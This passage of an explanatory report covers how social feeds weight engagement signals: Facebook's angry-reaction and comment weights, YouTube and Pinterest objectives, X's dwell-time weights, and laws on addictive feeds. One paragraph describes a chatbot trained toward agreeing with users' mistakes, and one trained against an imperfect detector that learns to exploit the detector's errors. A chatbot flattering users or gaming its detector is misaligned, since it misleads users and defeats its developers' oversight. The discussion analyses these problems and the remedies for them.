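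Creators are the other source of active recovery. In the model by Milli and colleagues, a creator's effort to raise a signal is proportional to the signal's weight divided by how hard it is to fake. With A at zero, nobody works to collect angry clicks for their own sake. But if enraging people is the easiest way to get comments, creators who want comments will keep doing it. The model probably understates this kind of recovery because it gives each signal a separate difficulty, which leaves out provocative headlines that raise several signals at once.

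### What a developer can do besides setting a zero

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weight | A change to the configuration | Kept signals correlate with A |
| Negative weight | A prediction of A for every item | It also penalises good items that attract A, and users may change how they use A |
| Adjusting the kept signals | Records of A during training | Signals can still reveal A in combination |
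| Filtering or relabelling the training data | A way to recognise A's influence in each example | The detector misses cases, and the model may learn A anyway |
| Changing the product so that users don't produce A | A redesign | The feeling behind A comes out elsewhere, and the developer can no longer measure it |

Facebook's zero weight on anger was a remedy of the first kind. A negative weight does more, but it depends on users continuing to click as they did before. Once people learn that an angry click lowers a post's ranking, some will use it to suppress posts, and others will stop using it on stories they want to spread.

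For a chatbot, the counterpart of a negative weight is a penalty on the unwanted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with users' mistakes. In the example above, this penalty is one point, equal to the advantage that agreeing replies had, and it returns agreement to 30 per cent. The developer needs a detector for agreement, which is hard to recognise when a reply only implies it through what it mentions or leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector also rewards the chatbot for exploiting the detector's mistakes.

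*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) includes a proof that a score can be independent of the best guess about an attribute and still depend on the attribute itself. Imagine equal numbers of four kinds of post, which have a 10, 40, 60 and 90 per cent chance of making a user angry. A detector flags the last two kinds as likely to anger users. A feed that promotes the 40 and 90 per cent kinds promotes half of the flagged posts and half of the unflagged ones, so its choices are independent of the detector's flags. Yet the posts it promotes anger users 65 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the rest.

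Neural networks may arrive at something like a negative weight without anyone specifying it. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, while pushing them to give positive answers equally often for two groups, such as men and women. They tested how accurately a simple classifier could recover the group from each network's last layer. In 71 of 72 pairings of task and group, accuracy tended to rise as they pushed harder for equal rates, and in one case it reached 98 per cent. The networks had learned to tell the groups apart in order to even out their answers. On some tasks, the researchers could closely reproduce a network's decisions by adding a weighted prediction of the group to an ordinary score, a combination similar to B − 0.8A.

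They found the same when they changed the training labels instead, which is evidence against relying on edited data alone. Filtering may work better when the unwanted influence comes from cues that a developer can find and delete, such as emojis in the replies that people rate. Lohaus and colleagues also argue that such networks are probably unlawful in many situations in the US, because they treat people differently by race or sex. A feed that ranks angry posts lower doesn't treat people differently in this way, so its owner has more freedom to use a negative weight than a lender would.

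Adjusting the kept signals is a compromise between using them unchanged and deleting them. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, trained a model to correct a revealing feature using the other features in the data. The model needs the protected attribute, A, only during training, so a feed's owner could in principle train it on data from users who had agreed to share A. In Californian census data, a very low level of education was 3.2 times as common among people of "some other race" as among everyone else. Corrections of different strengths reduced that ratio to between 2.4 and 1.2, and kept 89 to 51 per cent of the accuracy that education added to a prediction of income. However, the method corrects one feature at a time, so five corrected signals could each reveal little about A but still reveal a good deal together.

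Removing the angry button would stop users from producing the signal at all. The company would also lose the data it needs for a negative weight or a correction, and the easiest way to check whether angry posts still rise in the ranking because of their comments.

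## Facebook's internal experiments with reactions, comments and shares

One Facebook employee proposed removing the angry button, according to The Washington Post. The company kept the button but, after about three years of argument, stopped counting it. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. These are largely employees' posts and memos, which record what Facebook changed much better than the size of the effects.

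### How an angry face came to count as five likes

In 2017 people were posting and commenting less on Facebook. To reverse this, the company built a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave points to each kind of interaction. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, written for CNN Business, describes how staff settled the points in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The scale for the first half of 2018 was:

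| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare, for example one with at least five different words | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The scale therefore valued an interaction partly because it encouraged people to post again, which is different from whether a reader was glad to have seen the post. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the document didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. The scale also gave every emoji five points before the closeness adjustment, so a friend's angry face under a complaint about a cancelled train earned the same as a stranger's angry face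 under a family photo, even though only the first is a kind of support.

The Post found that the number was also high because Facebook tended to give very large weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. Live video at one stage counted for up to 600 likes. Publicly, Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

At least one employee anticipated the problem, asking whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would put more controversial posts and fewer agreeable ones in the feed (Nieman Lab, 2021). The same employee worried about spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." Mark Zuckerberg later made things worse by suggesting in a public reply that users could click the angry face to show that they disliked something, because the feed then showed those users more of it.

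### Three years of argument

The weights changed in this order, with a like always worth 1:

| When | Angry | Love | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news, false health claims and anti-vaccine posts. Research that year also described political figures as "weaponizing" the reaction. The link between angry reactions and these kinds of posts is only a correlation, and some of the reactions presumably came from people who knew the post was false. In the ranking, an objection still earned a post as many points as agreement did.

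Facebook's first attempt, in April 2019, was a mechanism to demote posts that drew a disproportionate amount of anger, though the documents don't make clear where Facebook used it or what it achieved. The same year, a data scientist found that demotions in general could fail on posts with very high scores. An average post scored a few hundred points, but the score had no upper limit and a few posts reached a billion. Cutting such a score in half left 500 million, which still put the post at the top of the feed. Reducing a signal's weight instead lowers its contribution before the points are added up.

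From July 2019 employees circulated proposals to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to nothing, because they had found that "wow" and "haha", as well as anger, were more common on toxic posts and misinformation. A later version kept "love" and "sad" at the value of four likes because they seemed safer. The change was easy to make, and staff expected it to raise "fewer policy concerns" than trying to detect toxic comments. But it required executives to accept that different emotions could have different values. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that make people angry. Facebook dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute, and a staff member wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution won out".

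Equal weights made sense, however, only if a click meant much the same thing everywhere. According to a December 2019 note quoted by Metz, people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

The first cut in 2020 avoided the dispute by lowering the weight of every reaction to 1.5, which removed more than half of anger's remaining weight without ranking any emotion above another. Uniform cuts removed 3.5 of the five points that anger had started with, and Facebook had to single anger out only to remove the last 1.5.

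New research helped Facebook decide to stop giving points for angry reactions. It found that users consistently disliked getting them on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This argument was easier to accept than one about anger's place in society, because the points were supposed to reward feedback that people found meaningful to receive. To choose the exact value, the team asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable" and then proposed 0, according to a July 2020 document that Metz quotes.

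Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", and its graphic suggested that Facebook had valued anger above happiness, when love, haha, wow and sad also counted for five points. This is a fair criticism of the headline, although the article itself says the weights were equal. Will Oremus, one of the article's reporters, replied that the bigger story was how arbitrary early choices become the status quo. Techdirt's rewritten version says that Facebook cut only anger to four points in 2018, which is probably a mistake. The Post reports that the company cut the weight of all the reactions, and the December 2019 note fits that account, because they all still had the same weight at that time.

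Reason (2021) took the objection further by comparing weekly clicks. Users clicked love 11 billion times a week and angry 429 million times, so at equal weights love seemed about 25 times as important to the feed. But these totals don't show how much each reaction affected the ranking, which depends on differences between posts. If every post had the same chance of a love reaction, love would add the same amount to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. A rare reaction concentrated on a few posts can change their ranking a lot, and the 2019 research suggests that anger was concentrated on certain kinds of posts.

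### What happened when the weight reached zero

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to one of the documents, users' activity didn't change. The Post concluded that there had been no trade-off after all.

The improvement is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of it came from setting the angry reaction's weight to zero. The Post's account doesn't give percentages or the length of the test. In the same round of changes, Facebook also raised the weights of the love and sad reactions and stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Previously, a comment consisting of a full stop had counted as much as fifteen likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. No longer counting them could by itself have reduced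 the reach of some bad posts.

The result also concerns the final step from 1.5 to 0, by which time anger was a small term beside comments. The two invented posts from the first worked example, the hiking photos and the council scandal, show why this matters. Keep the same predictions, but count a comment as 15 and an angry reaction as 1.5:

| | Hiking photos | Council scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Points from likes | 0.20 | 0.06 |
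| Points from comments | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Points from anger | 0.003 | 0.075 |
| Total with anger at 1.5 | 0.653 | 0.735 |
| Total with anger at 0 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Without anger, the scandal post loses a tenth of its score but still ranks first. When a comment was worth only 4 points, removing anger was enough to put the photos first. If real posts were often like these two, many feeds hardly changed, which would partly explain why activity stayed level.

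There is good evidence that ranking posts by comments and shares favoured some of the same posts as ranking them by angry reactions. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about which of his company's posts did well after the 2018 change (Wall Street Journal, 2021). A list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Metz describes an internal Facebook memo from November 2018, which found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers and sites. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that its emphasis on reshares pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent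 negative. Parties have an interest in blaming the platform for their own campaigns, so this is weaker evidence than the memo. Cunningham and colleagues cite an outside study by De León and Trilling of Mexican front-page news on Facebook in 2021. A rise of two standard deviations in angry reactions went with 21 per cent more reshares, the largest figure for any of the four emotions they report.

Some passive recovery was very likely, because Facebook still counted comments and shares and kept a positive weight on haha and wow, two reactions that its own researchers had linked to toxic posts. But recovery can't have been complete if the zero weight was what reduced misinformation.

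To measure the recovery, Facebook would have had to compare at least three random groups of users: one with anger still counted, one with anger at zero, and one with anger at zero and lower weights on comments and shares. It would then have had to measure how much anger the top posts in each group's feed were likely to cause. Facebook could predict this. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists an internal launch note on using "p(anger)", the predicted chance of an angry reaction, to reduce those reactions' effect on ranking. Nobody has published the three-way comparison or a test of active recovery, in which users who could no longer promote a post with an angry click wrote an angry comment instead, or publishers worked harder to provoke one.

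### Taking comments and shares out of political ranking

Facebook next removed those two larger signals for some topics only, but it began with a narrower change. In 2020 the company replaced a term in the ranking of political and health posts that credited a post for the interactions it was likely to gather after a user shared it. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook plan, proposes testing the removal of that term for all posts in countries at risk of violence. The month-long test would cover 4 per cent of users there, with 3 per cent split among three changes and 1 per cent as a control group. The other two changes would slow down posts that were spreading quickly through reshares and demote posts that had already passed through two or more reshares.

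The team gave two reasons for changes that apply to every topic. The classifier for political posts missed many of them in these countries, so an exclusion limited to politics would miss those posts too. Changing how posts spread also seemed more "defensible" to the team than judging individual posts. The plan describes removing the sharing term as having "proven effects" on misinformation in political and health posts, but gives no figures.

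Soon after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Meta's product directors Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, announced tests of a feed with less politics. They wrote that users had complained that politics was taking over, although it made up only about 3 per cent of what people in the US saw. In August they added that some kinds of engagement indicated better than others which posts people valued. The company was therefore putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts, and more on the predicted chance that a user would give negative feedback.

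The change went further than Facebook's public wording suggested. According to a 2023 Wall Street Journal account based on internal documents, quoted at length in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, Facebook had decided to "take away all weight" given to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. The company liked this approach because it didn't involve censoring opinions or relying on an imprecise system to judge what each post said, although it still relied on a classifier to decide which posts were political.

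People used Facebook less as a result, and the company accepted the decline. This difference from the angry reaction would be expected, since comments and shares had been worth far more points. Metz reports that MSI raised the number of daily users, revenue and the time people spent on their feeds during 2018, though by early 2019 the ranking team no longer thought it was an effective way to get people to visit more often.

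Meta's published results are favourable but limited. Stepanov and Gupta wrote in May 2022 that people in the tests reported seeing less content that they didn't find valuable. Almost any change that showed them fewer political posts would have that result, even one that removed good and bad posts alike. In July Meta applied the change worldwide because it had proved effective at reducing political content. Neither update includes a figure for anger or misinformation.

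For part of the time, Facebook also ran a second, harsher policy, whose failures could be mistaken for effects of the exclusion. In late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board told the company to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as far as possible. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality then fell more than views of less trusted ones. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. The policy came at a "high and inefficient cost", according to an internal analysis reported by The Washington Times (2023). Zuckerberg ended it by the end of June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*.

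Techdirt says quality dropped because established news outlets do much of the reporting on sensitive topics. A penalty on the topic demotes careful reports along with inflammatory ones. Removing the points for comments and shares should lower an inflammatory post's score more than a careful report's, if more of its score came from them. An internal presentation similarly reported that most users wanted at least as much political content as they were getting, and were bothered mainly by its divisiveness and misinformation.

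The share of US users who thought that Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60 per cent throughout. Social Media Today adds that the cut in political content didn't raise engagement, though Zuckerberg had hoped it would. The 60 per cent figure is little help in judging whether the cut improved anyone's feed, because general attitudes hardly respond to ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole shift to meaningful social interactions (MSI) raised the number of people giving the top satisfaction rating by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and those kept off it for six months.

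### Surveys, dislikes and quality scores

Facebook also tested signals that could partly replace comments and reactions. In 2019 it began asking users, "Is this post worth your time?" According to Meta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021), the company shows more posts like those that get a yes and fewer like those that get a no. Only a small sample of users sees these questions, so a model predicts everyone else's answers. When Facebook added this prediction to the ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

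Predictions of users' survey answers can help even when they are not very accurate. One platform at a workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Platforms commonly feed users' clicks and comments into the models that make these predictions, and Facebook's launch note for political posts is titled "Engagement-Based Worth Your Time". Comments can therefore affect a post's ranking even when they earn no points directly. This is less worrying than a weight on comments, since the model is trained to match what people say when asked. If angry comments tend to accompany posts that people call a waste of time, a good model will learn to count them against a post.

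Participants in the workshop said that platforms can also try out survey wordings until they find a harmless-looking one that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. When a company chooses a question this way, users have less say in the judgement than they seem to.

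In 2022 Facebook tested a model of the chance that a user would dislike a post. It learned from light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner. Adding it to the ranking had these effects compared with a control group:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Users call posts worth their time | +3.3% |
| Posts help users understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Posts lead to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
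| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8 to −10% |

These are the clearest published figures for any change in this history, and they come from adding a signal. A click on the X is private and shows more clearly than an angry face that the user doesn't want the post. Friends can see the angry face, which may express sympathy with the author as easily as dislike. Negative feedback is scarce, however; Facebook found that people use negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. Organised groups can also use negative feedback to bury posts they oppose, so some platforms cap its influence.

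The 12 per cent and 8 to 10 per cent figures measure different things on different posts, so they don't show which method works better. Both tests apparently left points for engagement in the formula and added something to offset them, so neither shows how much more Facebook would have gained by also dropping comments and shares.

The length of the experiments matters too. In the holdout with fewer quality terms, activity was up after a month but down after two years, presumably because users clicked on the extra clickbait at first and tired of it later. Over two years, the fall in use after the political exclusion might also have shrunk or reversed, and activity might have risen after the angry reaction's removal instead of staying level. Facebook has published no two-year result for either change.

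### Meta's policy since 2023

In April 2023 Stepanov and Gupta wrote that Meta was continuing to move political ranking away from engagement and towards survey answers. They also wrote that the company was looking at the comments on a post to help decide whether the post was political. Comments no longer directly raised a political post's ranking, but they could now help determine which ranking rules applied to it.

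*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracks users' reactions to news over nearly a decade and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Meta made many changes in those years, often gradually and around elections or the pandemic, so a drop in total reactions doesn't show how much of the effect came from removing comments and shares.

Meta changed course in January 2025, when it announced a new approach to political content. *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, says Meta will treat political posts more like any others, though users can still choose to see fewer of them. Taken literally, equal treatment would restore the weight of comments and shares. *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, a commentary on the January announcement, asked whether Meta would undo those exclusions,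 and whether it would do so everywhere, including in countries where it had limited reshares to prevent violence. The announcement didn't make this clear, and the later policy page doesn't mention the weights.

Meta's current technical descriptions, from June 2026, don't show how much reactions, comments and shares count in ranking posts. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predicted shares, likes and viewing time among the predictions used to recommend posts, and states no exception for politics. For posts from friends and followed pages, the system described in *Facebook Feed AI system* uses the number of comments on a post to help predict whether a user will scroll past it. It also predicts whether the user will open the list of people who reacted. Both documents list only some of the predictions and give no weights. Neither mentions the angry reaction, whose weight was still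 zero when Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever answered questions from *The Washington Post* in October 2021.

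## Dwell time and watch time: platform experience and legal limits

Users choose to react, comment or share, but they produce dwell time whenever they look at a post and watch time whenever they watch a video, whether or not they mean to tell the platform anything. A user who dislikes being measured can stop reacting, commenting and sharing, but can't read a post without spending time on it.

### What time adds to a click

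People click before they see the content, so clicks mostly measure the appeal of the title and thumbnail. Suppose a site shows each of two videos to 100 people. Ten people click on the first, which has a shocking thumbnail, and watch for an average of 30 seconds. Six click on the second and watch for an average of four minutes. The first video gets more clicks, but the second gets 24 minutes of total watch time compared with five for the first.

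Time spent is also a matter of degree. Participants at the platform workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe thought that how long someone spent on an item deserved more weight than whether they had seen it, if the aim was to keep users coming back.

The trouble is that a user who can't stop watching also comes back. When videos play automatically or a feed never ends, carrying on takes no decision and stopping does. Minutes then partly measure how hard the product makes it to leave, which is why critics suspect time of measuring compulsion. In a causal diagram like those of Farquhar and colleagues, time has a path of its own that a designer might want to cut:

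post shown → difficulty of stopping → time spent → reward

Another problem is that watch time favours long videos. Someone who gives up on an hour-long talk after eight minutes has watched for longer than someone who finishes a five-minute guide and uses it to fix a tap. Scoring the fraction watched corrects this but favours very short clips.

### YouTube's surveys and the tabloid test

In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time, rather than clicks alone. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run, according to a 2021 account by YouTube's Cristos Goodrow that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This is good evidence that clicks alone were a poor guide even to YouTube's own interests, but weaker evidence that viewers were better off, since retention would also rise if the new feed were harder to stop watching.

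YouTube later began to ask viewers questions such as "What did you think of this video?" Like Facebook, it used a model to predict the answers of people it hadn't asked, and a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues describes how it used those predictions in its ranking. People rarely choose anything but the top two points on a five-point scale, so one YouTube survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which let mildly pleased viewers choose a positive answer below the top.

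The surveys supplemented watch time. They can distinguish between two videos that people watched for equally long, if viewers rated one higher afterwards. They are less suited to detecting compulsion, because someone can enjoy each of twenty videos and still regret spending the evening watching them. YouTube has also asked people to rate their whole visit, and one 2023 version let them tick complaints about their homepage, such as too many "clickbait" videos.

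The best-known result comes from YouTube, which began to rank videos lower if its classifier judged them trashy or similar to tabloid stories. Three weeks into the test, watch time was down 0.5 per cent, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Goodrow gave these figures to John Doerr for *Measure What Matters* (2018), and Cunningham and colleagues repeat them from the book.

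As with Facebook's quality terms, a short launch test would have shown only the loss. The later recovery suggests that some of the time people spent on tabloid videos replaced time they would have spent on the site later.

The recovery doesn't show that watch time is safe to maximise if tests run long enough. YouTube's demotion passed because it eventually raised watch time. If people regretted a type of video but kept returning to it, demoting it would permanently lower watch time, and the same test would reject the change. A company worried about compulsion therefore needs some measure besides time to judge such a change.

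An average can also obscure effects on the people most at risk. Singh and colleagues (2021), also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, describe a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5 per cent of users most exposed to it. Such a change could matter a great deal to those users while barely affecting total watch time.

### Pinterest's saves and its longer sessions

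Pinterest is a site where people save images, called Pins, to boards. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, has argued that feeds tuned for viewing time fill up with things people can't look away from. He says Pinterest instead tunes its feed for deliberate actions, above all saving a Pin. The workshop's findings give this approach some support, because participants found that high-intent actions such as bookmarking were especially valuable for retention. Two of the workshop paper's ten authors worked at Pinterest.

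In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe what the company has recently added to its objective. They first looked for behaviour that predicts whether an occasional user will become a regular one. They took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and used their behaviour on a given day to predict whether they would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 per cent of them were that active.

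Several signals looked promising only because some people had seen more Pins than others. The researchers therefore divided each action by the number of Pins shown and compared the result with the same user's recent median. After this adjustment, clicks on Pins and light contact with many topics changed from good signs to bad ones, while saves remained a good sign. The predictions were only moderately accurate, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also predict return visits, so they support saves more as a signal of loyalty than of benefit.

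The main new reward counts what a user does after opening a recommended Pin, until the session ends:

reward = Σ γ^(i−1) × w(action i)

Here i numbers the steps after the recommendation, and w is positive for a save, a download or a screenshot and zero for enlarging a Pin or leaving. The discount γ is at most 1 and can give later steps less credit. The formula doesn't include time spent, so a user who looks at a hundred Pins without saving, downloading or screenshotting any adds no credit.

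Longer sessions still increase the reward indirectly. In an invented example with γ = 0.9, a save is worth 1 and a user saves something at every fifth step. The total reward is 1.04 after ten steps and 1.41 after twenty, so doubling the session length increases the reward by 35 per cent. For people who save at a steady rate, the number of saves is a proxy for session length.

Pinterest uses dwell time as a penalty in its ranking score. A model predicts whether the user will enlarge a Pin, leave it almost at once and do nothing useful afterwards, and the score gives that prediction a negative weight. Much like YouTube's use of watch time, this discounts clicks on content that disappoints users. With a one-second threshold for everybody, overall results improved, but over a longer period use declined among people outside Pinterest's core group of users. The team then kept one second for core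 users and cut the threshold to half a second for the rest.

Pinterest tested the changes on 1.5 per cent of its traffic for three to four weeks. It counted a session as "successful" if the user took at least one action from a broad list, including searching, saving a Pin and enlarging one.

| Change to the home feed | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
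| Penalty for very short looks | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| More weight on Pins outside a user's usual interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The reward for downloads and screenshots also raised weekly active users by 0.1 per cent, and a similar reward for saves raised successful sessions by 0.16 per cent. The penalty that uses dwell time added over three times as much viewing time as the reward for deliberate actions did. Users also hid and reported fewer Pins with this penalty in place, so at least some of the extra time probably came from better recommendations. A second version of the penalty, applied to the related Pins below an enlarged Pin, raised the number of sessions longer than five minutes by 0.70 per cent.

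Ready's argument is consistent with the paper if it is only about which behavior earns a reward. The positive terms reward deliberate actions, and dwell time is used only to identify quick exits. A Pin scores no higher when someone looks at it for a minute instead of ten seconds.

They fit less well if the claim is that Pinterest doesn't try to lengthen people's visits. Wang and colleagues list total time spent among their measures of success. They justify the reward by linking deeper actions to longer sessions, and longer sessions to faster return and better retention. In their data, people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner, at the median, than people with shorter ones. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and compulsive users would produce it too. They call a chain of related Pins a "rabbit hole". None of the reported results comes from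 asking users whether they were glad to have stayed longer, which would be the natural test of Ready's claim.

### How X counts seconds

Twitter's 2023 formula seemed to leave out time spent on a post while scrolling, but its documentation listed a reward for opening a conversation and staying for at least two minutes. By May 2026 the company, now called X, was measuring dwell both as a yes-or-no event and as a duration, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. The weights published that August were zero for the event and 0.004 for each predicted second.

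A weight of 0.004 per second of viewing can affect a post's score as much as a weight of 0.5 for a like, because likes are uncommon and every viewer spends some time. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04 to the score, more than the 0.025 added by a 5 per cent chance of a like. If one post is likely to hold a viewer for 30 seconds and another for five, their scores differ by 0.1, the same as for a 20-percentage-point difference in the chance of a like. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the real effect depends on how the model scales its predictions and how widely they vary.

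X seems to be moving further in this direction. In October 2026, Elon Musk described work on models that better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X didn't say how much weight these predictions would have relative to the existing ones.

X's code from early December gives a like a weight of 0.708. Opening a post and staying at least ten seconds gets 0.385, a little over half as much. These figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which Mick, a user, interprets each release with help from an AI model. The formula also includes a prediction of whether the viewer will finish a video longer than 30 seconds, but its weight is zero. X had only just built this feature, so the zero may mean that it isn't ready rather than that X objects to the signal. Mick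 gives no new figure for the weight on each second.

The same release comes closer to excluding signals for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. An automated check labels these posts, and X says its ranking no longer counts predicted replies to a post labelled as fishing for them. It treats shares and clicks the same way. Mick thinks the rule is probably active but couldn't confirm it, because the final switch isn't in the public code. The rule targets gaming more precisely than a zero weight for every post, because ordinary posts still get points for replies. But Mick doesn't list time among the signals a labelled post loses, so such a post could still gain from holding people's attention.

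### Rules that limit signals

No platform described here has entirely stopped using dwell time or watch time. Some lawmakers have gone further and barred the use of almost every behavioural signal, though only for certain users.

| Rule | What it limits | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Ranking by information about the user | Under-18s without parental consent | Takes effect on 25 January 2027; under challenge in court |
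| California's SB 976 | Much the same | Under-18s without parental consent | An appeals court declined to block the feed rules in September 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Ranking by profiling | Users of very large platforms who choose a feed without it | Binding on the first such platforms since August 2023 |
| EU cases on addictive design | Features and recommenders that encourage compulsive use | All users, especially minors | Preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 |

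No known measurements show how any of these rules has changed young people's use or well-being. New York's rule can't have had its intended effect yet, and evidence about the others comes mainly from company experiments with similar features.

### New York and California

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, passed in 2024, prevents covered platforms from using minors' personal data to recommend posts to them, according to MediaPost's *NY Social Media Restrictions Take Effect In January* (2026). Platforms therefore can't base these recommendations on clicks, likes or viewing time. Without a parent's consent, young users' feeds would contain only posts from accounts they follow, according to AM 920 The Answer's *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape*. The Act also restricts notifications at night. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes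 Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* dates the final rules to 28 July 2026.

The New York law applies to services that carry users' own posts and personalise feeds to maximise engagement. Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) reports that a service is covered only if at least 20 per cent of users' interactions come through such feeds.

The state regulates these algorithms because it considers them addictive and harmful to children, as PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026) reports. If the concern is compulsive use, the law is broad and imprecise, because it treats a save, which a user makes on purpose, the same as a minute of viewing. A platform that ranked a teenager's feed only by what she had saved would still need her parent's consent.

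A ban on all information about a user's past behaviour closes off most ways of recovering the banned signals through proxies, because nothing in that user's own record can serve as a substitute. But the definition concerns information about the person receiving the feed, so it appears to allow ranking posts from followed accounts by how long other people watched them. Posts that are hard to stop watching could still rise that way.

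California's SB 976, also from 2024, defines an addictive feed in similar terms. At first it covered only users whom a company actually knew to be minors, but from 1 January 2027 companies must make a reasonable effort to establish users' ages. The law also requires like counts to be hidden from minors by default, but this does not change which signals the ranking uses.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Instagram study in which hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent and had no effect on general well-being. This result gives no reason to expect much from the like-count rule. It is weak evidence about the effects of feeds, because the study did not change which posts people saw.

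### The platforms' objections

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged both laws in court. It sued California in 2024, and in November 2026 it asked a federal judge to block New York's rules before they start (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026).

Its central argument in California was that choosing which posts to show is speech protected by the First Amendment. The US Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), holding that a platform engages in expression when it arranges a feed according to its own content standards. But the court did not decide whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to what users do online, without any such standards.

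A feed that maximises only predicted watch time looks like the case the court did not decide. A company that gives angry reactions zero weight because it thinks they spread bad posts has made its own judgement about what its feed should contain. Excluding signals may therefore give a platform a stronger claim to constitutional protection than it would have with a feed built purely on behaviour.

The federal appeals court for California largely ruled against NetChoice in September 2025, but it blocked the rule on like counts. It found that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works, so a trade association couldn't settle the question for all its members. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits that November, where they can present evidence about their own feeds.

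Another objection is that age checks affect everyone. New York requires platforms to verify users who claim to be over 17, and PoliticsNY lists methods including identity documents, images or video, and cross-checks of email addresses and phone numbers. To stop using a teenager's clicks, a platform has to collect new information about adults. The objection is strongest against documents and face scans, and weaker against checks that use details a company already holds.

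Platforms also argue that feeds without personalisation are worse. In one experiment, a semi-chronological Facebook feed contained a larger share of untrustworthy sources. But a platform could still demote such sources for everybody under a ban on personal signals.

### The European Union's option and its cases on addictive design

The Digital Services Act is less strict for adults. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. The rule is based on the user's right to choose, and platforms may still make the profiled feed the default.

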